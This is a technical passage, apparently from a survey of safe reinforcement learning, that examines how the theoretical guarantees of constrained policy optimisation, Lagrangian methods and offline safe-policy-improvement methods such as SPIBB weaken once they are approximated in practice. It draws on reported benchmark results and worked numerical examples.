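The prediction can be wrong only because the two policies visit different states. The proof first shows that the error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the difference between their distributions of visits, then that this difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average change in the policy. The average is easy to estimate from samples. Earlier bounds used the largest change in any state, which cannot be determined from samples.

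### An update that provably stays within the limit

Total variation distance is never more than √(KL/2), a fact known as Pinsker's inequality, so the bound also works with KL divergence. The update that Achiam and colleagues can prove safe looks for a policy with a high reward advantage, minus a penalty for moving away from π. It considers only policies that satisfy

J_C(π) + E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + β√KL ≤ d, where β = √2 γε/(1 − γ)².

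Here d is the cost limit. The divergence is measured from the previous policy, unlike the earlier penalty, which was measured from a fixed base policy. If the first policy stays within the limit, every later one does too, and expected reward never falls. The problem then always has a solution, because the agent can keep its current policy.

The drawback is that β is large, about 14,000ε when γ = 0.99. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that the current policy's cost and the new policy's predicted cost are both 1 below the limit. Then √KL can be at most 1/1,400, which allows a divergence of 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The CPO experiments allowed 0.01 nats per update, about 20,000 times as much.

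The penalty on reward causes a similar problem. For small steps, the gain in reward and √KL both grow in proportion to step size, so with a large penalty coefficient fixed in advance, the best update may be to leave the policy unchanged. The exact coefficient would shrink as the new policy gets closer to the old one, but computing it would require checking every state.

### What the trust region gives up

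CPO drops both penalty terms and simply requires the average KL divergence from π to be at most δ. The policies that meet this requirement make up the trust region. Achiam and colleagues took the idea from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm without cost limits that had worked well on simulated robots. The new policy may now break the limit, but their Proposition 2 bounds the excess:

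J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, any policy's discounted cost is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so the bound is vacuous once ε exceeds about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the excess to about 5,600ε and lowers the threshold for ε to about 0.036.

An ε of 0.07 means that, in the worst state, following the new policy for one action adds only 0.07 to the expected discounted number of unsafe steps. Because ε is a maximum over all states, a single rarely visited state next to a hazard can raise it above the threshold.

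Shrinking the trust region reduces the worst-case excess only slowly, because the excess depends on the square root of δ. If ε is 0.5, guaranteeing an excess below one unsafe step requires a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, half a million times smaller than the one in the experiments. Typical violations may be far smaller than the bound, since it describes a worst case and CPO's prediction is accurate for small enough changes to the policy, but the theorem doesn't ensure this.

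### From the trust region to a program

Solving even the trust-region problem exactly is impractical for a neural network. The program makes the following substitutions, starting with the one just described.

| Substitution | What the program does | Effect on the cost guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region for penalty | Limits the average KL divergence to δ | Weakens the limit from d to d plus the excess in Proposition 2 |
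| Linear reward and cost | Extrapolates both from their slopes at the current policy | The proposed step may break the predicted cost limit |
| Quadratic KL | Approximates the divergence by its curvature, a matrix H | The proposed step may leave the trust region |
| Conjugate gradients | Solves equations involving H approximately, without inverting it | Adds a further error to the proposed step |
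| Sampled estimates | Estimates costs, slopes and H from one batch of runs | The true cost or divergence may exceed the estimate |
| Line search | Shrinks the step until the estimates meet both limits | Repairs the errors in the three rows above the estimates, but only as far as the estimates are right |
| Recovery step | Reduces cost and ignores reward when no allowed step meets the limit | Proposition 2 no longer applies |
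| Cost shaping | Adds a predicted risk to the cost before applying the limit | Adds a safety margin of unknown size |

The approximations that look crudest do little harm to the cost bound, because Proposition 2 requires only that the new policy satisfy the two constraints, not that it be the best one in the trust region. If the line search could check those constraints exactly, errors from the linear cost, the quadratic divergence and conjugate gradients would lose some reward but leave the bound intact. These approximations also save a great deal of computation, since the policy for the simulated humanoid has about 9,000 parameters and H therefore has about 81 million entries.

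Sampling errors are more harmful because the line search relies on the same samples. In one task, the four-legged Ant robot collects apples and should touch at most 0.2 bombs per run on average, and each update uses 200 runs. Suppose the robot actually touches one bomb on 25% of its runs. If we ignore discounting, the average would still be 0.2 or less in about 6% of batches, and the program would treat the policy as safe in those cases.

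The program also estimates advantages with neural networks, which can introduce errors that more runs don't remove. For the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues had to reduce the weight given to distant costs in these estimates. Otherwise the program greatly overestimated how quickly the cost changed with the policy, and took unsafe steps. They chose the setting by trying three values, which meant letting the agent take some of those unsafe steps.

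The recovery step has no comparable theory. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region can meet it, the program takes the step that should reduce the cost fastest. Achiam and colleagues don't bound how many updates it takes to get back under the limit.

Cost shaping is the only substitution that makes the method safer. It adds to the cost the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. Because this term is never negative, a policy that keeps the shaped cost under the limit also keeps the real cost under it, even if the estimate is poor. However, nobody has shown that this safety margin is large enough to cover the other errors.

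### Lagrangian methods and their averages

The main alternative to CPO is to subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight λ, and to adjust λ during training. This is the Lagrangian approach, and the usual rule is

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)).

The Lagrangian rule raises the weight on the cost while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. CPO instead recalculates the weight from scratch at every update. Achiam and colleagues note that the Lagrangian rule guarantees that the policy it converges to will meet the limit, but not that the policies during training will.

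The rule does limit the average cost over many updates. Each update raises λ by at least α(J_C(π) − d), so if λ starts at zero, adding up K updates gives

average of (J_C(π) − d) ≤ (final λ)/(αK).

With α = 0.01 and a final λ of 5, the average cost over 1,000 updates is at most 0.5 above the limit. If λ stays bounded, the average excess cannot stay above zero in the long run. But high and low costs can cancel out in an average, so a learner whose policies alternate between costs of 10 and 40 meets a limit of 25 on average while breaking it half the time.

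Achiam and colleagues used a Lagrangian method to train a simulated robot, Ant, to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. Ant roughly respected the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. The constraint cost then rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier λ could. Starting with λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

### How CPO did in tests

In the original experiments, CPO kept the cost close to its limit on all five combinations of robot and task. The Lagrangian learner repeatedly overshot or overcorrected, although it used the same kind of trust region. Fixed penalties were even harder to tune. With a penalty of 1, Ant ignored the safe zone, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn reward. Most of these comparisons used the shaped cost. In a separate test of the real cost, CPO nearly met the limit without shaping and did better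 with it.

Two years later, a larger comparison by Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, contradicted this result. They trained several algorithms on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, where simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode on average. The table gives results relative to PPO without a cost limit, averaged over three runs per environment.

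| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO has a theorem about every update, but it removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such theorem, removed 97% but earned less than a third of CPO's reward. TRPO-Lagrangian is a closer comparison because it uses the same kind of trust region as CPO, and it also had a much lower cost than CPO.

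The gap was widest for the four-legged robot Doggo, where CPO's excess cost was slightly higher than unconstrained PPO's. PPO-Lagrangian stayed near the limit there but earned no reward.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors in environments harder than those in the earlier tests. They also left out cost shaping, the only substitution that adds a margin. They tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results may not show each algorithm's best performance. The observed violations are consistent with Proposition 2, which allows much larger ones.

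### How much the recovery rule explains

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, suspected that CPO owed its safety mostly to its recovery step. To check, they built a baseline with no constrained update, which only maximises reward when its latest policy is within the cost limit and only minimises cost when it is over. They compared the two methods on 12 Safety Gym tasks, starting every safety method from the same initial policy, trained only to avoid costs.

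The share of policies that broke the limit during training ranged from 0% to 89% for CPO and from 0% to 94% for the baseline. On two Doggo tasks, neither method produced any unsafe policies. This is weak evidence of safe learning, because the robot started safe and learned almost nothing. On all four Doggo tasks, CPO earned less than 2% of unconstrained PPO's reward.

The recovery rule seems to account for most of CPO's safety improvement over PPO, while CPO's constrained update adds a little more safety and lowers reward somewhat. This is a weaker claim than that of Sikchi and colleagues, who call the baseline competitive and conclude that the recovery rule is enough to explain CPO's performance. In their figures, the baseline broke the limit more often than CPO on nine tasks and less often on one, and it earned more reward on nine. Averaged over all 12 tasks, 46% of its policies were unsafe,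 compared with 37% for CPO and nearly 100% for PPO.

PPO-Lagrangian did worse than CPO on this measure, with 54% of its policies over the limit. This is compatible with its good result in the Safety Gym study, because a learner that hovers around its limit exceeds it about half the time, even if each violation is small. The safe starting policy probably also helped CPO.

### A limit in every state

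Sikchi and colleagues then tried to avoid the error in the fork example altogether. Building on earlier work by Chow and others, they replace the limit on total cost with a limit in each state. Suppose that in every state the new policy's action has a cost advantage of at most

(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π)).

The exact formula for the change in cost then gives J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ d − J_C(π), so the new policy's cost stays within the limit d whichever states it visits.

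At the fork, the current cost is 0.01 and the limit is 0.03, which leaves 0.02 to share between two decisions. With 0.01 for each, the robot may take the cliff path on up to 20% of trips and run there at most 11% of the time. Its true cost is then at most 0.022. The condition is a conservative approximation that leaves some of the permitted cost unused, but it does not require predicting where the robot will go.

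The proof doesn't cover the runnable version, which estimates the advantages with neural networks, samples states instead of checking them all, and takes an approximate step. But the runnable version also replaces the hard limit with a logarithmic penalty that rises steeply as the estimated advantage approaches the limit, which leaves some room for error. On 11 of the 12 tasks, at most 4% of its policies were unsafe. On the remaining task 34% were unsafe, but even training on cost alone had failed to find a safe policy there.

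### A trust region that shrinks near the limit

CPO's cost limit has no effect on an update until the policy is close enough that the update could break it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that this is one reason CPO overshoots the limit, along with noisy cost estimates. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds to the KL divergence a barrier term that becomes infinite at the limit, so every policy in the trust region is safe.

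A learner that started with a safe policy and solved this problem exactly would never break the limit. But the barrier depends on the new policy's expected cost, which the learner can't know before running that policy. Milosevic and colleagues therefore use CPO's prediction, which brings back the error from the fork example.

With a logarithmic barrier, if m is the remaining margin below the limit and x is the predicted rise in cost, the barrier term is

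−ln(1 − x/m) − x/m.

If this term has weight 1 and the trust region size is 0.01, a single update can use at most about 13% of the remaining margin. The policy therefore slows down as it approaches the limit, while CPO could use the entire margin in one step. The experiments used a gentler barrier based on x ln x, which had worked better.

The worst-case bound has the same form as CPO's. The barrier shrinks the trust region, so the error term can be smaller, but only a steep barrier can make it much smaller. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that a version with exact gradients and infinitely small steps never leaves the safe set and converges to an optimal safe policy. The proof assumes finite state and action sets and a model that can represent every policy.

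In practice, C-TRPO still sometimes exceeds its cost limit. It then reduces only cost, as CPO does. It continues until the cost is below 80% of the limit, so that it doesn't immediately exceed the limit again. On eight tasks with five runs each, its final policies were within the limit and its reward was competitive with the best of nine other algorithms. Its total violation during training was lower than that of the other high-reward methods. P3O, a penalty method, violated the limit even less but also earned less reward. Milosevic and colleagues found that C-TRPO's performance depends closely on how accurately it estimates costs.

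### When the limit is zero

A limit of 25 unsafe steps makes little sense if each one is a collision with a person. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the limit to zero and shows that CPO can then get stuck. Suppose the cliff path leads to a valuable parcel and is unsafe only if the robot runs. The best policy takes the cliff path and always walks. A robot that still runs sometimes is over its limit, so CPO's recovery step reduces unsafe steps as fast as it can, partly by making the robot less likely to take the cliff path. In the paper's version of this problem, CPO never makes the robot more likely to choose the valuable path than it was at the start.

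Wagner and colleagues' own update requires a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction achievable within the trust region, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They prove that in a finite MDP, the ideal version of this update converges to the lowest achievable cost and, among policies with that cost, to the highest reward. This guarantee applies to the end of training and doesn't limit violations along the way. They assume that training takes place in simulation or somewhere equally harmless.

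The runnable version combines a step that would raise reward with one that would lower cost. The convergence theorem does not apply to this version. The paper proves only that, given exact gradients, a short enough step lowers the cost, and doesn't lower the reward if the two goals don't conflict too strongly.

They tested it on seven tasks, with five runs each and a limit of zero for every algorithm.

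| Task | SB-TRPO: episodes without a violation | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: episodes without a violation | CPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.43 | 77% | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.53 | 93% | −1.4 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 2.4 | 86% | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 2.1 | 82% | −0.89 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 49 | 99% | −3.8 |

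SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task, but on Car Goal a third of its episodes still contained a violation. CPO was safer on most of the harder tasks because it hardly attempted them. A limit of zero also puts the older algorithms at a disadvantage. C-TRPO's barrier requires a policy's cost to be strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero because costs can't be negative. In a Lagrangian method with a limit of zero, λ can never fall, so a learner that becomes too cautious stays that way. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their method with safeguards at deployment, such as the filters in the previous section.

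### Leaving room for curvature

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, limit how the policy's parameters change instead of how far its action probabilities move. Let V(θ) be the expected cost minus the limit for a policy with parameters θ, so that the policy is safe when V(θ) ≤ 0. Their method picks the direction ξ that is closest to the steepest increase in reward among those that satisfy

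αV(θ) + ∇V(θ)·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where the designer chooses α and β. Far below the limit, ξ may raise the cost. At the limit it may not.

The squared term is what makes steps of finite size safe. Suppose the slope of V changes at a rate of at most L. Then a step of size h gives

V(θ + hξ) ≤ V(θ) + h∇V(θ)·ξ + (Lh²/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ (1 − αh)V(θ) + (h/2)(Lh − β)‖ξ‖².

If h is at most 1/α and at most β/L, the right-hand side is never positive when the current policy is safe, so the new policy is safe too. CPO's provable penalty grows in proportion to the step, but the penalty here grows with the square of the step, so it matters much less for small steps. The designer must know L or overestimate it, which is hard to do for a neural network.

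The learner also has to estimate V and its slope from data. The 2025 algorithm can reuse episodes from older policies by reweighting them. Its theory assumes that every policy gives every action a probability of at least ν. If ν is 0.1 and an episode has 20 actions, the general bound requires 10⁴⁰ times as many old episodes as new ones for the same accuracy, though a tighter bound applies when the old policies are similar to the current one. The assumption can also conflict with safety. With ν at 0.1, the corridor robot would have to dash on at least 10% of its trips, so it could never meet a limit of 5% on falls.

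The humanoid study described at the start extends this method to estimates with a systematic bias, such as those from PPO. Mestres and colleagues (2026) prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability V stays below

ζ + e + (√n b + e)² / [2α(β − Lh)]

throughout training. Here ζ is the largest bias in the estimated cost, b is the largest bias in any component of its slope, e is the tolerated sampling error, n is the number of parameters and h is the largest step. If training starts with an unsafe policy, the excess shrinks towards this level. With αh = 0.01, the contribution of the initial violation halves about every 69 updates.

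Because of the factor √n, the bound is useful for large networks only if the bias per component is very small. If n = 100,000, e = 0.01 and α = β − Lh = 1, a bias of 0.01 per component makes the last term about 5, which is vacuous if V concerns the probability of a collision. Cutting the bias to 0.001 lowers the term to about 0.05. A designer who knew the whole bound could subtract it from the limit and restore exact safety with high probability, but calculating the bound requires knowing how biased the estimates are.

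Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The humanoid performed whole-body movements, and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions. The researchers acknowledge that the practical version does not meet some of the theory's assumptions, including the minimum number of episodes discussed earlier. Even if it did, a guarantee about training would have covered only the simulated robots, because the safety of the real ones also depended on how closely the simulator matched them.

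## Improving on an existing policy from recorded data alone

Constrained policy optimisation collects new data after every update. A hospital or a power plant may be unable to let a half-trained policy act, and may have only records of what its current policy did. Safe policy improvement uses such records to find a new policy that, with high probability, earns at least about as much reward as the old one. "Safe" here refers only to reward, so the new policy need not be any less dangerous than the old one.

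Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard. A simpler rule, which copies the old policy wherever data are scarce, is quick to compute and has a proven guarantee. But the guarantee requires millions of observations of each action in each state, and the experiments used about ten.

### Comparing two policies in the same uncertain world

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from a model estimated from the records, with a limit on how far each estimated set of probabilities can be from the truth. All the environments within those limits form a set Ξ. If ρ(π, ξ) is the expected reward of policy π in environment ξ, and π_b is the old policy, the goal is to find the π that maximises

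min [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ)], over all ξ in Ξ.

The old policy scores zero on this measure, so the best score is never negative. If the true environment is in Ξ, the solution is therefore at least as good as the old policy.

Bounding each policy's reward separately would be easier, but it can miss obvious improvements. In an example from the paper, the new policy earns 1 point more than the old one on a well-understood first decision. Both policies then enter the same poorly understood stretch, which either adds or subtracts 10 points.

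| | Stretch turns out well | Stretch turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Old policy | 10 | −10 |

The new policy is better than the old one by 1 point in either case. But a designer who compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the old policy's best, 10, will reject it. The same test would find the old policy worse than itself, because its worst result, −10, is below its best.

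Comparing the policies in a shared environment is computationally much harder. To find the worst environment for a single policy, one can work backwards through the states and give each action its most harmful outcome. This method fails for the difference between two policies, because a harmful outcome in a state they both visit lowers both rewards. Whether it increases the difference depends on how often each policy reaches that state and what each would earn afterwards, which in turn depends on the outcomes in other states. Petrik and colleagues prove, by reduction from the satisfiability problem, that finding the worst environment for the comparison is NP-hard even when the new policy is given.

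The best policy may also have to be randomized. In another of their examples, one change to the old policy gains a point in the first of two possible environments and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees a gain of half a point on average.

They offer two approximations. The first is to find the policy with the best worst-case reward and adopt it only if that reward beats the old policy's best case. This test is conservative and rejects the new policy in the table. The second is to assume that the model makes no errors about the actions the old policy takes. The old policy's reward is then known, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

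That assumption is often nearly true because the old policy produced the data, but it is not guaranteed, so the second method is a heuristic approximation. The method did best in most of the tests, which simulated a website's customers and a battery that trades electricity. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that if the old policy takes every action at least occasionally, the method ignores all uncertainty in the estimated model.

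### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, avoids the hard comparison. It counts how often each action was recorded in each state. If an action was recorded fewer than N times in a state, the new policy must take it there with the same probability as the old policy. The remaining probability goes to the action that looks best in the estimated model among those recorded at least N times.

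Suppose each fall now subtracts 40 points from the corridor robot's reward. A dash then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points on average, compared with 7 for creeping and 4 for walking right. The old policy walks right on 50% of its trips, creeps on 40% and dashes on 10%, for an average of 5.3 points. In 100 recorded trips it dashes ten times, and there is a 35% chance that none of those dashes skids. A learner that relies on records without a skid will value a dash at 10 points and always dash, which earns only 5 on average. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB keeps dashing at 10% and creeps the rest of the time, for an average of 6.8 points.

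The theorem limits how much worse than the old policy the new one can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

ζ = [4V/(1 − γ)] √[(2/N) ln(2SA2ˢ/δ)] − (predicted gain).

V is the largest total discounted reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the exponent s equals S. The predicted gain is the improvement in the estimated model. A designer doesn't know it before training, so setting it to zero gives the threshold for a chosen loss:

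N = 32V² ln(2SA2ˢ/δ) / [ζ²(1 − γ)²].

One of Laroche and colleagues' test problems is a grid with 25 squares, four moves, a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.95. The old policy earns 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. To limit the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence, we need

N = 32 × 25.6 / (0.1² × 0.05²) ≈ 33 million

observations of an action in a given state before the policy may change how often it takes that action there. The results in the paper mostly use thresholds between 5 and 20. At 20, the theorem allows a loss of about 128 points in a problem where nobody can earn more than 1, so the bound is vacuous.

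The rule still worked well when Laroche and colleagues repeated their grid experiments on 100,000 random datasets and averaged the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning from the estimated model sometimes produced terrible policies even from large datasets, because the old policy had tried some actions only once or twice. SPIBB nearly always matched or beat the old policy, except with low thresholds and very small datasets.

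One variant can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but cannot raise it. It did even better in most tests, although it has no guarantee. A competing method subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions. With a penalty weight of 0.003, its average performance was excellent, but some runs were disastrous. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it ignored the goal.

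The theorem allows a loss of ζ, and a probability δ of losing more, which later users can easily overlook. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), for example, applies the same rule to games with several learners and describes it as guaranteeing that performance cannot fall below the old policy's.

### From counts to pseudo-counts

Counting works only if the same states recur. A helicopter whose position and speed vary continuously is almost never in the same state twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Laroche and colleagues' deep-learning version, SPIBB-DQN, replaces the count with a pseudo-count. Each record of the same action adds 1 minus the distance between the recorded state and the current one, or 0 if the distance is more than 1. For example, ten records at a distance of 0.5 count as five observations.

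The theorem relies on real counts to bound the error in each estimated probability. A pseudo-count bounds that error only if nearby states behave alike, which may not be true at the edge of a cliff. The pseudo-count also depends on the units, since measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would make most records too distant to count. The neural network that estimates future rewards adds errors that the theorem doesn't cover either.

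In a simulated helicopter task, ordinary deep learning from the records produced policies worse on average than the old one. SPIBB-DQN improved on the old policy's average with any threshold of at least 1, and on its average over the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of at least 8. As with the grid, finding the right threshold required testing policies in the simulator, which isn't possible when only the records are available.

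*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the common strategy in current work as keeping the policy close to actions supported by the data, or lowering the estimated value of unsupported actions. This strategy has the same purpose as SPIBB's rule but does not meet the condition in SPIBB's theorem.

### A proof that relied on a false assumption

SPIBB either forbids any change to an action's probability or allows any change at all. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this with a budget for each state:

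Σ e(s, a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε, summing over the actions a.

In Soft-SPIBB, the uncertainty e(s, a) shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so the probability of an action with four times as many records can change twice as much for the same share of the budget. Nadjahi and colleagues described the method as provably safe under some assumptions.

"Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping" proves two theorems. The first applies only if, in every state, using the new policy for one action and then returning to the old one has an estimated value at least as high as following the old policy throughout. Soft-SPIBB is sure to meet this condition only if it stops after a single round of improvement. The second theorem covers the full method but assumes that uncertainty grows slowly enough along a path that the uncertainty about the next state and action is, on average,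 at most κ times the uncertainty about the present ones, where κ is less than 1/γ.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption fails in very simple environments. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to either of two final states with equal probability. If the records contain 100 visits to the first state, each final state has about 50. Half as many visits means √2, or 1.41, times as much uncertainty, but with a discount of 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of less than 1.05.

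With n equally likely final states, the factor is at least √n, and an uneven split of the visits makes it larger. Two final states are enough to break the assumption for any discount above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also checked randomly generated problems that Nadjahi and colleagues used, and for discounts above 0.6 they found no old policy and dataset for which the assumption held throughout.

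The counterexample invalidates the proof but doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB produces bad policies. Only one action is available in the example, so the new policy is identical to the old one and can't be worse.

### What the repair costs

Scholl and colleagues based their repair on the first theorem, which also needed correcting. Its proof applied a statistical inequality to values calculated from the estimated model, and they knew of no valid way to do that. They instead used averages of the total rewards observed after each action. Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and requires the new policy to look at least as good by these averages as the old one in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's loss is then at most εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest possible total reward in a single run.

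With both methods tuned for performance, the corrected one did only slightly worse than the original. But the tuned settings had δ = 1, so the theorem held with a probability of at least zero. Requiring an informative guarantee reduces performance much more. This was tested on Wet Chicken, a 25-state problem in which a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The old policy scores 29.5 and the best possible policy 43.1.

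With ε = 0.01, the new policy is guaranteed to score at least 21.5. The table gives the average of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

| Recorded steps | Corrected method | Corrected method, sharper inequality | DUIPI (and its estimated minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 (26.5) |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 (29.5) |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 (37.6) |

The sharper inequality accounts for how much the observed rewards vary. With either version, 10,000 steps produced almost no improvement, and even a million steps left the guaranteed score 8 points below the old policy's. The theorem also assumes that the observed totals are independent, which is not true of totals from overlapping parts of one long recording.

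DUIPI, an older method that penalises actions with uncertain values, did best with a million steps. Its minimum score is not proved, because the method ignores correlations between errors and assumes that values are normally distributed. No run of any method scored below its minimum, which suggests that the minimums may be too low.

SPIBB was not in this comparison. Scholl and colleagues calculated that it would need a threshold of 1,832,114 to limit its loss to 8 points, whereas they had used a threshold of 7 in their performance tests. The best performer among SPIBB and its relatives was a version of Soft-SPIBB, also without a proof, that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget.

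### Getting by with less data

SPIBB's theorem contains the term 2ˢ because an action might lead to any of the S states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by breaking each outcome into a series of yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the action led to the first state, then, if not, whether it led to the second, and so on. Each question involves a single unknown probability, which is easier to estimate than a whole distribution. The questions appear only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. The logarithm becomes ln(8S²A²/δ), which grows far more slowly with the number of states.

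For the settings of the grid example, the formulas give these thresholds:

| States | Original theorem | Yes-or-no version |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 34 million |

A further refinement by Wienhöft and colleagues lowers the threshold, but for 100 states it still exceeds 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice. So their experiments started from a small threshold for SPIBB and calculated how far it could be lowered without weakening the guarantee. On the grid, the policy began to improve with about half as much data. But the guarantee they preserved was already vacuous. In the earlier example, the threshold would fall from 20 to about 11, and the guarantee would allow a loss of 128 points at either threshold.

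Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, use knowledge about the environment to learn more from the same records. If a floor is equally slippery everywhere, dashes in thirty different cells all provide evidence about one skid probability. They also discard any action whose best possible result is worse than another action's worst possible result. On some tasks these techniques reduced the data needed by about a factor of 100. A more exact way of discarding actions took six hours to check one action in one state.

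With pooling, one wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the five environments, the worst runs did worse than the old policy, and the shortfall was larger with pooling than without it. Engelen and colleagues point out that all these losses were within the theorem's limit, but in one task that limit was about 2,895 points. They set the threshold by hand, at 200 or 1,000. With 25 states, four actions and a discount of 0.95, a threshold of 200 allows a loss of roughly 25V, although no two policies can differ by more than 2V.

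### When the old policy is itself unsafe

Even a perfect guarantee of improvement is of little use if the old policy often causes accidents. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield built from the same records. The designer has to supply a list of unsafe states and say which moves are possible, but not how likely they are. For each possible move, the records give an estimated probability with a margin of error of

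√[ln(2/δ_T)/(2n)],

where n is the number of times the action appears in that state, and δ_T is that move's share of the total allowed chance of error. The shield blocks an action if, in the worst environment within these margins, it would lead to an unsafe state with a probability above a limit θ, even if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards.

In the corridor, suppose a tenth of recorded dashes skid, θ is 20%, and a total error chance of 10% is divided among the four possible moves from cell 3. The shield allows a dash only once the margin shrinks to 10 percentage points, which takes about 220 recorded dashes. That is far more practical than 33 million, but longer tasks need more data because errors add up.

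The limit applies to each decision separately, regardless of the risks the agent has already taken, so risks can add up over a run. The budgeted shield for known models prevents this.

Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on four problems, with SPIBB thresholds of 3 or 7. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man-like maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The shield's theorem assumes that every state has at least one action within the limit. In states with no such action, the program allowed the actions that came closest, and the guarantee no longer applied.

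## Where the guarantees break and which approximations keep them

The seven ideal objectives are intractable for different reasons, and their approximations differ in how much of the proof they preserve. Where a row lists two approximations, the one closer to the theorem comes first.

| Case | Ideal | Why it is infeasible | Substitute | Where the proof fails | What guarantee remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
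| Cautious imitation | Take an action only as often as every credible model of the demonstrator would | Too many models to weigh | A few trained networks | The networks may all be wrong about the demonstrator | None |
| Closeness to a trusted policy | Limit the divergence from a person's policy | Nobody knows the person's probabilities | Divergence from a model trained on human behaviour | Being close to the model doesn't mean being close to the person | Excludes only what the model gives zero probability |
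| Exploring with a way back | Keep the chance of getting home above δ | NP-hard | Average environment with a penalty; learned reset policy | Nowhere for the penalty; the learned estimate may be too high | Full for the penalty, one plan at a time; none for the learned policy |
| Bounding harm | Use the highest credible probability of harm | Too many theories to search | Posterior average from a trained network | The average may be below the true probability | None on the true risk |
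| Safe states | Compute the exact safe set | The grid grows exponentially with the number of coordinates | Neural network | Some unsafe states may look safe | After testing, a limit on how common failures are |
| Constrained updates | Penalise each policy change enough to stay within the cost limit | The provable steps are uselessly small | Trust region and sampled estimates | The predicted cost may be too low | A loose limit, if the estimates are right |
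| Improving an old policy | Maximise the guaranteed gain over it | NP-hard | Copy it where data are scarce, with a low threshold | Nowhere, but the threshold is far too low | A vacuous limit on the loss |

NP-hardness weakened the guarantees surprisingly little. For both NP-hard objectives, researchers found a stricter or simpler rule that runs quickly and has its own proven guarantee. Engineers lost that guarantee later, when they replaced the rule's calculations with a neural network's estimates or set its threshold about a million times too low.

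Methods with proofs are also less likely to have public code. The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues has 18 entries for algorithms that learn by interaction under a limit on expected cost. All twelve entries without a safety guarantee have public code, compared with two of the six that have one. Only one of those six guarantees covers training as well as the final policy.

### How the proofs break

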